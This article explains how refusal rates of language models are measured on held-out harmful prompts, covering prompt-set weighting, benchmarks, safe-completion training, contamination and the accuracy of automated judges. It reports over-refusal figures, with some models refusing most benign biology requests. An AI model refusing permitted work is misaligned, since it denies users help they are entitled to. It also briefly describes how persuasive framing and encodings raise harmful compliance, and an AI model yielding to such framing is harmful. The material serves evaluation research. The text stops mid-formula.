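# Measuring refusal rates on held-out harmful prompts: judge reliability, sample size and the requests still refused

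## What is a refusal rate and how is it measured?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as fraud, violent crime or building weapons. A refusal rate measures how often a model declines. To calculate it, an evaluator gives the model a fixed set of harmful requests, counts the responses that do not deliver what was asked for, and divides by the number of requests. A model that refuses 16 requests out of 100 has a refusal rate of 16% on that set.

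Measuring a refusal rate requires a definition of refusal, because a response can apologise and then answer in full, or run for a page and provide nothing useful. A *refusal* is a response that does not deliver the harmful content requested, whether or not it says so openly. *Compliance* is a response with substantial content that serves the harmful request, even if it includes a disclaimer. *Partial compliance* falls between the two and is a response that delivers a recognisable part of what the user asked for but withholds the rest.

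A refusal rate describes one model tested with a particular prompt set, judge (the procedure that labels the responses) and group of generation settings. Changing the prompts, the judge or the settings can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

### Who reports refusal rates, and which way is good

Developers publish refusal rates, or similar measures, in system cards, which are documents released with a new model that describe its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of a fixed set of adversarial prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity for which the model refused to provide unsafe assistance. Anthropic instead reports a "harmless response rate". In its August 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, this rate was 98.76% (±0.29 percentage points) on requests that violated the company's usage policy.

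Academic groups compare models from several developers on the same prompts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and found that 77% of the 3,200 attempts ended in a message that did not comply. The rate for individual models ranged from 55% to 91.5%.

Organisations that build a product on a model have reason to test the product as well as the model. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, tested two chatbots before launch with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 more elaborate versions of them. The safety score is the number of safe responses divided by the number of prompts, and the remainder is called the attack success rate. The paper uses refusal as a practical stand-in for safety, because a general safety classifier can miss what a particular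 product ought to do. For example, a chatbot that handles refunds should perhaps not discuss self-harm at all, even if its answer would be kind and harmless.

Researchers also use refusal rates to study models that have been altered after their original safety training. Goh and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the examples are benign. Comparing refusal rates before and after such a change shows how much of the behaviour remains. Researchers who are trying to make a model refuse less, unlike a safety team, count a low rate as success.

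Nearly everyone wants a low refusal rate on harmless requests. Refusing them is called *over-refusal*, and developers report it alongside their safety figures because a model that declined everything would score perfectly on harmful prompts. Improving one rate can worsen the other. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refuses more. In other kinds of test, a refusal results in missing data. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) concerns evaluations of bias, in which a refusal yields no rating to analyse. Every refusal that its hand audit confirmed came from a single model, Llama 3.1.

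### The procedure

To measure a refusal rate, the evaluator first fixes a set of prompts and keeps them out of all training and tuning, which makes them a *held-out* set. Otherwise, a good score might only mean that the model had been trained on those requests. For half of the fixed adversarial prompts in the Astra card, OpenAI used an attacker model that had supplied no training data. The mix of prompts also affects the refusal rate, since models refuse some kinds of request far more than others.

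Refusal rates can also depend on generation settings. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, and the temperature setting controls how often it draws less likely tokens. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) aims to preserve refusals at high temperature, which implies that temperature can affect them. Many models also have a mode in which they reason at length before answering. Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.45% of violating requests in its standard mode and 99.06% with extended thinking, while Li and colleagues saw shifts of at most 1.5 points in the four models they tested in both modes. The system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before the conversation, is another setting to hold constant.

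Limits on response length can change how a response is labelled. The annotators in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* worked with responses of at most 128 tokens, some of which break off in mid-sentence. This limit suits a study of how refusals begin, but a judge who sees only the first hundred words or so cannot know whether the model would have apologised and then provided the requested content.

The evaluator must also decide whether to test the model alone or the whole application. OpenAI runs its main safety evaluations without system-level safeguards to see how the model itself behaves. Goh and colleagues send prompts to the whole application, including its filters, and look only at the final output.

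The model then answers each prompt, once in the simplest design. Because sampling is random, the same prompt may get a different answer on a second run, so some evaluators collect several. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) generated four responses to each of about 9,000 prompts and graded each response separately. The Astra card's tests with adaptive attackers use a stricter rule, under which the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of *n* attempts. This success rate can only fall as *n* grows, so it is not comparable with a rate from single responses.

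A judge labels each response. The judge may be a search for phrases such as "I can't help with that", a trained classifier, or a second language model with written instructions. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 written criteria and had it label 7,376 responses. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a codebook that they had first tried out on human annotators. Because every judge makes mistakes, Goh and colleagues advise evaluators to check theirs against human labels.

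What remains is the division:

refusal rate = number of refusals ÷ number of prompts asked

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator gives 100 held-out harmful prompts to a model that complies with most of them. Ten are explicit requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or for minor-adjacent content (sexual or exploitative content that involves, or appears to involve, children). The other 90 cover fraud, hacking, violence and similar matters. The model replies to every prompt, and the judge labels 16 of the replies as refusals.

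| Prompts | Asked | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit CBRN or minor-adjacent | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| All others | 90 | 8 | 8.9% |
| Whole set | 100 | 16 | 16% |

When a model complies with most of the set, the refusals that remain, like these 16, are called *residual refusals*. The overall refusal rate of 16% doesn't describe either group of prompts well. It would have been about 23% if the set had contained 20 explicit prompts instead of ten, with the same refusal rates within each group.

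### Rules for the hard cases

Two evaluators can calculate different refusal rates from the same responses if they treat hard-to-classify ones differently. Lee and Kondor label responses as comply, refuse or ambiguous, and give six rules for cases that a phrase search tends to get wrong. Li and colleagues use full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance, and tell annotators to read the whole response and label it by what it does, regardless of what it claims to do.

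There is no real dispute that a disclaimer followed by the requested content counts as compliance. Lee and Kondor call it "safety-washed compliance" and count it that way because the response still contains the harmful material. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, has a similar "refuse-then-leak" rule. The same reasoning applies to fiction and adopted personas, so a story that contains the harmful specifics is compliance. *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark of medical answers, has a useful test for borderline mixtures. The test is to remove every "consult your doctor" and similar phrase, and ask whether the rest could still support the user's medical judgement. If it could, the response is an answer with too many disclaimers; otherwise it is a deflection.

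Responses that stay on topic but give no usable detail are harder to classify. Lee and Kondor count them as refusals because the actionable specifics are missing. Under Li and colleagues' codebook, the annotator has to ask whether the response delivers a recognisable part of the task. If a user asks for a script for a particular fraud and gets a general account of how such frauds work, Lee and Kondor's rule makes that a refusal. An annotator using Li and colleagues' codebook could defend either partial compliance or non-compliance. The choice matters most for models that often comply partially. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from China, refused 134 of 200 prompts in its reasoning mode and complied partially with 17. Its refusal rate is 67% if partial compliance counts as compliance and 75.5% if it counts as refusal. An evaluator using a two-way label has to pick one of these and should say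 which.

A reply that only asks a clarifying question is hard to classify because it neither provides the requested content nor declines to. Lee and Kondor label such a reply ambiguous when the prompt is benign but underspecified, and they keep ambiguous responses in the denominator, so the refusal and compliance rates no longer add up to 100%. When the prompt is harmful, the reply fits the definition of a refusal because the user has received no harmful content. But most tests stop after one reply, so they cannot show what the model would have done once the user answered. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as tending to ask what a requested artifact is for before starting work on it, and the measured refusal rate for a model with that habit may be too high.

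Sometimes no text comes back at all. The provider of a model may run a separate filter that stops a request before the model sees it, or suppresses the output. Evaluators have handled this in at least three ways:

- *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) records a block as a refusal and attaches a flag, so that a reader can take the blocks out again.
- *BioDisclose* scores a block as no disclosure in its main analysis, which concerns the deployed system as a whole, and then repeats the analysis with blocked requests removed from the denominator.
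- Li and colleagues keep blocks as a category of their own, with 58 cases among the 3,200. In a further 17 cases the judge model itself refused to label the response.

The refusal rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranges from 55.0% to 64.5% on the same set of labels, depending on the denominator and whether filter blocks count as refusals. Of 200 prompts, 110 drew a refusal in the model's own words and 69 drew full or partial compliance. A filter blocked 19, and two responses went unlabelled. Dividing 110 by all 200 prompts gives 55.0%. Dividing by the 179 labelled responses gives 61.5%. Counting the blocks as refusals gives 129 out of 200, or 64.5%.

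Whether to count filter blocks as refusals depends on the question. A person who wants to know what users can obtain from the service should count them. They are misleading as evidence about the model, because the filter is a different system with its own errors. Anthropic states that the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 will continue to block some benign or borderline uses as a precaution. In an extreme case from *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning problems, filters blocked 585 of 600 attempts with that model, which scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 problems that got through. Counting those blocks as refusals would give almost no information about the model's willingness to answer.

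### Safe completions

A two-way label suits a model that either answers or declines. OpenAI trained its models to do one or the other until GPT-5, in 2025, when it introduced what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion training. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the older approach with two prompts that ask for the same technical information, one in neutral wording and one in slightly more suspicious wording. The earlier model o3 answered the first in full and refused the second outright.

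The newer method grades the output instead of the apparent intent of the request. It teaches the model three modes of response: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays at a general, non-operational level, and a refusal that offers the user somewhere else to turn. During reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model learns from scores on its own responses, each response earns a reward

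*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is adherence to the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A fully harmful answer has *s* = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful. A curt refusal has *s* = 1 but a low *h*, so it earns little. When a full answer would break the policy, the model does best with a response that stays within the rules and still gives the user something, such as general background, a warning or a lawful alternative.

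These responses are the hardest for a judge to sort into two categories. Yuan and colleagues grade the helpfulness of safe responses from 1 to 4, and their grade 3 covers both responses that partially address the request and responses that offer a concrete alternative. In the terms used above, partially addressing the request is partial compliance, while offering only an alternative is a refusal. The difficulty also extends beyond OpenAI's models. Across the 16 models that Li and colleagues tested, 39% of refusals came with substantive alternative help.

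The training method could considerably affect a measured refusal rate. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with each method. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model scored more than a full point higher for helpfulness, at a similar level of safety. A judge that looks for curt refusal phrases might well report fewer refusals from that model, with hardly any change in the amount of unsafe output. OpenAI now uses "safe completion rate" as its primary metric, which measures whether the response and the model's actions break OpenAI's safety policies and does not require a refusal.

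### Why a refusal rate is not a rate of harm

A refusal rate gives every compliance the same weight. Yuan and colleagues graded the harmfulness of unsafe responses separately, on a four-level scale that combines how bad the outcome could be with how likely it is. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, they rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, against 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. Two models could produce the same number of unsafe responses but differ almost threefold in the number of serious ones. A compliance label also doesn't show that the content is correct, or that the user could not have found it in a library. In the invented example, the two compliances among the ten explicit prompts might matter more than the 82 among the rest, or they might be worthless as instructions, but the figure would be 16% either way.

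The prompts also aren't a sample of what people ask. OpenAI built its main benchmark around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. What happens after deployment also depends on things the test leaves out. Goh and colleagues point out that an application with a poor score may still be safe enough to release if, for instance, its users have to log in under their own names. They also note that a perfect score does not mean zero risk, because responses vary from run to run and the judge makes errors.

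## How does the choice of prompts affect the rate?

A refusal rate is an average over a set of prompts, and whoever assembles the set decides how many prompts of each kind go into it. For a set with two kinds of prompt, explicit and other, the overall rate is

*R* = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

where *w* is the explicit share of the set, *a* is the refusal rate on explicit prompts and *b* is the refusal rate on the others. For the hypothetical model described earlier, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is about 0.089. Its overall rate rises from 16% to about 30% if explicit prompts make up three tenths of the set instead of one tenth, although the model is the same.

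| Explicit share of the set | Refusal rate of the same model |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 16.0% |
| 30% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 44.4% |

The mix of prompts can also change which of two models has the higher refusal rate. Suppose a second model refuses 40% of explicit prompts and 15% of the others. On the set with 10% explicit prompts, it refuses 17.5%, slightly more than the first model. On the set with 30%, it refuses 22.5%, well below the first model's 30.2%. An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by publishing the rate for each category, so that readers can apply their own weights.

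### What the existing sets contain

Evaluators usually take their prompts from published sets. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, examined ten of these sets. They used GPT-4 to sort 3,656 prompts into categories, read the ones that didn't fit, and revised the categories until four of the researchers agreed that no more changes were needed. The prompts were spread very unevenly across the final 44 categories. Fraud, hacking and sexual content had many prompts, while self-harm had about a third as many as fraud. A model that handled self-harm badly could therefore still get a good overall score.

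The new set has ten prompts in each of the 44 categories, 440 in all. It excludes requests that a model could satisfy with a safe answer, such as a hostile question that invites a rebuttal, so that refusing would nearly always be the right response.

Using the same number of prompts for every category is still a choice of weights, and in SORRY-Bench it gives legal advice and religious promotion the same weight as terrorism. Biological and nuclear weapons share a category with drugs and guns, and crimes against children share one with child labour. These two categories supply 20 of the 440 prompts, or 4.5%. Even if all 20 were explicit, the hypothetical model would refuse only about 12% of a set with that mix. Xie and colleagues expect users to select the categories that concern them, which seems a better use of the set than reporting an average over all of them.

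Three other sets are common in work on refusals:

| Set | Prompts | Main contents | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510, of which 400 are text-only | Cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, copyright, misinformation, harassment, other illegal acts | Written by hand |
| Do-Not-Answer | 939 | Information hazards, malicious uses, hate, misinformation, harms from interacting with a chatbot | Generated by GPT-4, then edited and filtered by people |
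| StrongREJECT | 346 in Xie and colleagues' overview, 313 as released | Illegal goods, non-violent crime, hate, disinformation, violence, sexual content | Handwritten, borrowed and model-generated |

Of the three, only HarmBench has a main category for chemical and biological weapons, and none has one for child abuse. Their overall rates are therefore poor evidence about whether a model still refuses those requests.

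Do-Not-Answer also contains prompts that hardly count as harmful. One sample item on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* page asks whether a former employee has ever sued the language-learning company Duolingo. GPT-4 replied that it knew of no public record of this, and the annotators labelled the reply safe. They gave the same label to a reply that suggested lawful steps to someone facing a drink-driving charge. The benchmark's headline score is the share of harmful responses, so subtracting it from 100% does not give a refusal rate, because the remainder includes safe answers like these.

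The same models can rank differently on different prompt sets. In a comparison Xie and colleagues compiled from published results, a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 complied with 10.7% of SORRY-Bench requests and Llama 2 70B with 12.3%. On HarmBench, GPT-3.5 complied with 33.0% and Llama 2 70B with 2.8%. Xie and colleagues warn against attributing such differences to the prompts alone, because the tests also used different judges and settings. HarmBench, for example, normally applies 16 attack methods to its requests.

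### Saturated sets

A prompt set is saturated when most models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page marks the benchmark as saturated. The page uses responses from 81 models to the 400 text prompts, asked without the attacks, so the original, harder test may not be saturated.

The lab does not label Do-Not-Answer this way, but models had little room to improve on it from the start. Six models from 2023 gave harmful responses to between 0.3% and 9.1% of its prompts. StrongREJECT seems to leave similarly little room for models with ordinary safety training. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, the unsafe rate was 0% for Llama 2 70B and 3% for GPT-4.

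Saturation matters less when the model under test mostly complies. Dolphin 2.6, a version of the open model Mixtral without the usual refusal training, had an unsafe rate of 78% on StrongREJECT, which leaves room to measure a change in either direction. An old prompt set that no longer distinguishes between commercial chatbots can therefore still be useful for studying residual refusals.

### Differences within one topic

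Refusal rates from different prompt collections aren't necessarily comparable, even when the collections cover the same narrow topic. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen collections, released between 2023 and 2025, that test whether models refuse to write malicious code. The collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and use incompatible malware categories. Some contain direct requests for a program, while others hide the purpose, spread the request over several turns or give the task to an agent that can run code. Young and Moody decline to pool the refusal rates because they think a combined figure would be uninterpretable.

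RMCBench, one of the collections, shows the effect of the prompt mix in real data. Eleven models refused 40.4% of requests that described the malicious program in words but only 11.5% of requests that started from existing code. The overall refusal rate was 28.7%, which implies that about 60% of the prompts described the program in words. If that share had been 40%, the same models would have refused about 23% of all requests.

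Young and Moody also mention their unpublished test of thirteen coding models. The models refused nearly all requests to explain something harmful, but complied much more often when the matching request was for working code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. If that result holds up, the refusal rate on a set described only as "cybersecurity" could depend heavily on how many of its prompts ask for working code.

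### Wording

Xie and colleagues wrote all 440 of their basic prompts as instructions, then produced 20 variants of each, for a total of 8,800 further prompts. The variants cover six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four encodings and five languages other than English. For each variant, the judge still compares the response with the original request.

Modest changes in style affected compliance in the eight models tested. Technical vocabulary raised it by 8 to 19 percentage points in every model. Phrasing the request as a question lowered it in six of them, by as much as 13 points for Mistral 7B. Persuasive framing had a much larger effect. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the plain instructions and with 82% to 95% of the persuasive versions, depending on the technique.

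A refusal rate can rise because models don't understand the prompts, as happened with the encoded ones. Mistral 7B complied with 67% of the plain prompts and almost none of the encoded ones. Most of the models could not read the encodings and produced nonsense, which counts as a refusal because it contains no harmful content. Translation into Malayalam, Tamil or Marathi had the same effect on three weaker models, whereas several more capable ones complied more often in those languages than in English. An evaluator who tests unusual formats should include some harmless requests in the same format to check whether the model understands them.

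### What holding prompts out achieves

Even if nobody trains on the test prompts, a team can fit a model to them by using them to choose between versions. Suppose a team that wants fewer refusals builds ten versions of a model, each with a true refusal rate of 16%, and measures all ten on the same 100 prompts. If the results vary independently, the lowest result will be about 10% or 11% on average, purely by chance. A team that picks that version and reports that figure will probably understate its true refusal rate. To avoid this, the team needs to choose the version on one set of prompts and measure it once on another.

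A held-out set doesn't help much if its prompts closely resemble the training prompts. MalwareBench, one of the collections in Young and Moody's review, has 3,520 prompts, made by applying eleven rewriting methods to 320 requests. If an evaluator held out a random tenth, almost every test prompt would have another version of the same request in the training portion. Splitting by the original request avoids this by keeping all eleven versions on the same side.

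Different published sets can also contain near-duplicates. JailbreakBench took some of its prompts from HarmBench and from an older set called AdvBench, and part of JAWS-Bench reuses RMCBench. A researcher who trains on AdvBench and tests on JailbreakBench may therefore be testing on some of the training requests.

Xie and colleagues checked their own set for overlap with a measure called Jaccard similarity. For two prompts with word sets *A* and *B*, it is

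*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| ÷ |*A* ∪ *B*|

or the number of words the prompts share divided by the number of different words in the two together. They compared each prompt with its closest match among more than 3,600 earlier ones, and the average similarity was 44.5%. Of the 440 prompts, 26 were identical to an earlier one and 75 had a similarity above 80%. The measure is cheap but crude. It misses a paraphrase that uses different words, so a low score cannot prove that the request is new.

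Contamination is harder to rule out, because a prompt the evaluator has held out may still be on the public web, where the model's developer could have collected it as training data. Xie and colleagues raise this possibility for SORRY-Bench and suggest keeping a private set of prompts, though they are unsure whether contamination will become as serious for safety tests as it is for tests of ability. Contamination could raise the measured refusal rate if the model has learned to refuse the 440 familiar requests but complies with new ones, or lower it if the model was trained to comply with published prompts but still refuses new ones.

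*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of biology prompts, withholds its 15 most dangerous requests and publishes only a cryptographic hash of each. A hash is a short code that changes if the text changes, so a researcher who later gets access to the prompts can confirm that nobody has altered them. But outsiders can't judge whether the hidden prompts are well chosen, and a company whose model receives them through its own servers could in principle keep a copy.

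Even unseen prompts can overstate how well a model refuses harmful requests if they come from the same narrow source as the training prompts. The two sets may share a template, a style or a short list of topics, and the model may have learned to refuse only prompts with those features. Young and Moody report that fine-tuning on the 10,084 training prompts in MOCHA, another of the malicious-code collections, improved rejection rates by up to 36% on MOCHA's own test prompts and by up to 32.4% on outside benchmarks. These are best cases, but the outside results suggest that much of the improvement carried over to other sources, which MOCHA's test prompts alone could not have shown.

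### Why harmful prompts are not enough

Xie and colleagues point out that Goody-2, a chatbot that declines every request, would count as the "safest" model on SORRY-Bench. An evaluator also has to ask harmless questions, preferably ones that resemble the harmful ones, to tell such a model from one that recognises harm. XSTest, an early set of this kind, has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts.

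RefusalBench applies the idea to protein design. It contains 47 groups of three prompts, and each group sets the same task for different proteins. The benign version concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline version concerns one from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version concerns a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. The 15 withheld prompts are separate from these groups and are open requests for help in making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. An unrelated benchmark, also called *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models decline to answer from flawed documents.

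In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues put every prompt to 19 models five times. Eight models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous requests. Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the benchmark, now lists nine on its *RefusalBench* results page, after Claude Opus 4.8 was added with two of the three judges replaced. These nine refuse between 3% and 91% of benign prompts. The table gives the original figures for six of them and for one model that refuses almost nothing.

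| Model | Refusal of clearly dangerous prompts | Refusal of benign prompts | Youden's *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 3.0% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 3.8% | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 57.9% | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.6% | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 91.5% | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.01 |

Youden's *J* is the refusal rate on prompts that the model should refuse minus the refusal rate on prompts that it should answer. It is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing, so Kimi and Mistral score close together despite behaving in opposite ways. A purely harmful set would miss the change between the two Claude versions. Both refused all of the clearly dangerous and dual-use prompts, but refusal of benign prompts more than doubled.

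*J* depends on which prompts the evaluator decides a model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score drops from 0.92 to 0.13 if the dual-use prompts replace the clearly dangerous ones, because it refused only 17% of the dual-use prompts. Whether that is a failure is debatable, because these prompts keep a legitimate research context. One of them asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which might be a step towards an antidote. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a set that addresses this problem explicitly, with 149 dual-use prompts that models should refuse for the general public but answer for verified researchers, and 144 harmless or near-boundary prompts that they should always answer.

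The benign rates also describe the service a user reaches, which may include more than the model. All of Anthropic's refusals of the 15 dangerous prompts were filter blocks. In a smaller test that tried four alternative system prompts on 36 of the prompts, refusal rates changed by 27 to 87 percentage points for the three models from other developers and by at most 7 for the two Claude models.

Over-refusal rates also depend on the mix of prompts. On benign proteins, the four Claude models together refused 10% of requests to predict a structure, 84% of requests to design an enzyme and all requests to make a protein more stable, though the last figure comes from only three prompts. The models' overall over-refusal rate would have been much lower on a benign set made up mostly of structure prediction.

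If a model still refuses 16 of 100 harmful prompts, it is useful to test it on harmless prompts about the same subjects as those 16. If it refuses explicit requests about chemical weapons but answers questions about laboratory safety and the history of arms control, it is still distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. If it refuses all of these, it may only be reacting to the topic.

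## How reliably do automated judges recognise refusals?

On ordinary responses to harmful requests, the better automated judges agree with human annotators about 90% to 96% of the time. Searching for refusal phrases is less reliable, with accuracies of 77.5% and 90% in two recent comparisons. Many of the responses in these tests were easy to classify. When researchers tested four judges only on responses that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, the four did little better than chance.

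### The three kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a list of phrases that tend to occur in refusals, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". A short program labels a response a refusal if it contains any of them. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, tested a list of 31 such strings from HarmBench. A list takes almost no computation, labels the same response the same way every time, and lets anyone see why. But because it ignores meaning, it misses refusals that use other wording, and it can count a full answer as a refusal if the answer opens with an apology or a character in a story says "I cannot". Adding phrases reduces the misses but tends to produce more false alarms.

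A trained classifier is a language model, usually a small one, further trained on responses that people have labelled. It can recognise a refusal in new words if the response resembles refusals in the training data. The SORRY-Bench judge is a version of the open model Mistral 7B trained in this way, and it runs on a single graphics processor. WildGuard is another open classifier that detects refusals. Some classifiers return a score instead of a label. The StrongREJECT judge, for example, scores the harmfulness of a response between 0 and 1, and the evaluator chooses the threshold above which a response counts as harmful. A classifier applies the definitions used to label its training data. If those definitions treat partial compliance as compliance, an evaluator who wants to treat it as refusal needs a different judge.

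The third option is to give a general-purpose language model the request, the response and written instructions, and ask it for a label. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 about 6,000 tokens of instructions and 25 examples that people had labelled. Researchers can change the definition of refusal just by editing the instructions. The main drawback is cost. Quan and colleagues had about 20,000 responses to label and chose the SORRY-Bench judge over GPT-4o, which needed a paid call for each response. The provider of a commercial model can also change or withdraw it, which makes the labels hard to reproduce.

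A language model may also decline to act as a judge. When Li and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8 on 100 responses, Anthropic's service returned no usable label for five of them. Those five were responses to requests about malware, toxic gas and an attack on civilians. Four of the five were refusals, close to the overall rate of 77% found by human annotators, so dropping them would hardly change that rate. But it would remove evidence from the most explicit requests, which matters to anyone who wants to know what a model still refuses.

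### Comparing a judge with people

To validate a judge, an evaluator has at least two people independently label a sample of responses, settles any disagreements, and compares the judge's labels with the final human labels. *Accuracy* is the share of responses for which the judge's label matches the human label. *Sensitivity* is the share of true refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and *specificity* is the share of true non-refusals that it labels as non-refusals.

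Accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. In the sample of 100 with 77 refusals, a judge that labelled everything a refusal would be 77% accurate. Cohen's kappa allows for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they usually do. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that labels everything a refusal scores 0, because *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.77.

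In Quan and colleagues' test, the phrase list agreed with people on 77.5% of responses. People labelled 47% of the responses as refusals and the list labelled 28.5%, so chance agreement is 0.47 × 0.285 + 0.53 × 0.715, or about 0.513. Kappa is therefore (0.775 − 0.513) ÷ (1 − 0.513), or about 0.54.

### Results on ordinary responses

Quan and colleagues asked 32 models to design proteins resembling natural toxins. They sampled 200 responses across all the models, and two annotators labelled each one as refusal or compliance. The annotators agreed on 90.5% of the responses (kappa 0.81) and settled the rest by discussion, which left 94 refusals and 106 compliances. The table compares the verdicts of three judges with these labels. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

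| Judge | True refusals found (of 94) | Compliances labelled as refusals (of 106) | Accuracy | Kappa | Resulting refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 53 | 4 | 77.5% | 0.54 | 28.5% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 87 | 13 | 90.0% | 0.80 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, without examples | 84 | 2 | 94.0% | 0.88 | 43.0% |
| Human consensus | 94 | 0 | – | – | 47.0% |

The phrase list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly ones in which the model declined indirectly. It raised few false alarms, so nearly all of its errors lowered the measured refusal rate. GPT-4o made the fewest errors. The SORRY-Bench judge made more, but its missed refusals and false alarms largely cancelled out, so its refusal rate is slightly closer to the human figure than GPT-4o's. Relying on this would be risky, because the errors might not cancel on a set with a different share of refusals.

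Quan and colleagues note that the SORRY-Bench judge's kappa of 0.80 closely matches the 0.81 between the two annotators. This comparison slightly favours the judge, because the 0.81 measures agreement between two individuals, while the 0.80 measures the judge's agreement with the consensus labels. The annotators disagreed on 19 responses, and with only two possible labels, the consensus had to match one annotator each time. If they kept the labels they had agreed on, the average annotator matched the consensus on about 95% of responses. GPT-4o came close to that, but the SORRY-Bench judge made about twice as many errors as the average annotator.

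Two other comparisons found similar or better accuracy for judges of the same kinds. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models from 2023 and 2024. WildGuard's labels were 96.3% accurate against human annotation, and phrase matching was 90.0% accurate.

Li and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-5.5, the slightly harder task of distinguishing full compliance, partial compliance and refusal. It matched the human labels on 95 of 100 responses, with a kappa of 0.857. The choice between recent models seems to have made little difference, as GPT-5.3 with extended reasoning reached 0.886 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.848 on the responses it labelled. The two human annotators agreed on all 100 responses, but they had co-written the study and refined the labelling rules together over three pilot rounds. People new to the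 instructions would probably agree less often.

These samples are too small to rank the better judges, since a judge that makes five errors in one set of 100 responses could easily make two or ten in another. But they show fairly clearly that a good classifier or prompted model finds many refusals that a phrase list misses.

### Why phrase lists vary so much

A phrase list works well only while models use the phrases on it when they refuse, and those phrases have changed. In early 2024, more than 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models included an apology. By early 2026, between 0% and 4% did. The table shows this change along with results for two other model families that Li and colleagues tested. In an implicit refusal, the model never directly says that it won't do what the user asked, so the reader has to infer it.

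| Model | Refusals with an apology | Implicit refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 2% |
| GPT-5.3 | 4% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 22% |

GPT-4o's refusals are very easy to detect with a phrase list. Most of them gave no reason, and 72% of those consisted of one identical sentence that began with "I'm sorry". An evaluator whose list contained only apologies would find about 148 of GPT-4o's 157 refusals but only about 7 of GPT-5.3's 175. The evaluator would therefore measure refusal rates of about 74% and 4% on the 200 prompts, even though GPT-5.3 refused more often.

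No one would rely on such a short list, and the decline of apologies can't fully explain the misses. Across the 16 models, 90% of refusals were still explicit, so a list with enough ways of saying "I can't" or "I won't" should find many of them. But the wording varies widely, and a model can also reply "No", say that it isn't going to help, or say that it won't write that kind of thing. Implicit refusals are even harder to detect, because the model may only condemn the request or switch to a safer subject. They make up 22% to 34% of refusals in the Qwen models, depending on the model and on whether it reasons before it answers. A model's date is also an imperfect guide to its style, since Llama 3.1, one of the older models in the comparison, never apologised.

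The difference between 77.5% accuracy in one study and 90% in the other may also reflect the mix of responses. Quan and colleagues' list had a sensitivity of 56.4% and a specificity of 96.2%. If *q* is the share of refusals in the sample, its accuracy is

0.564 × *q* + 0.962 × (1 − *q*)

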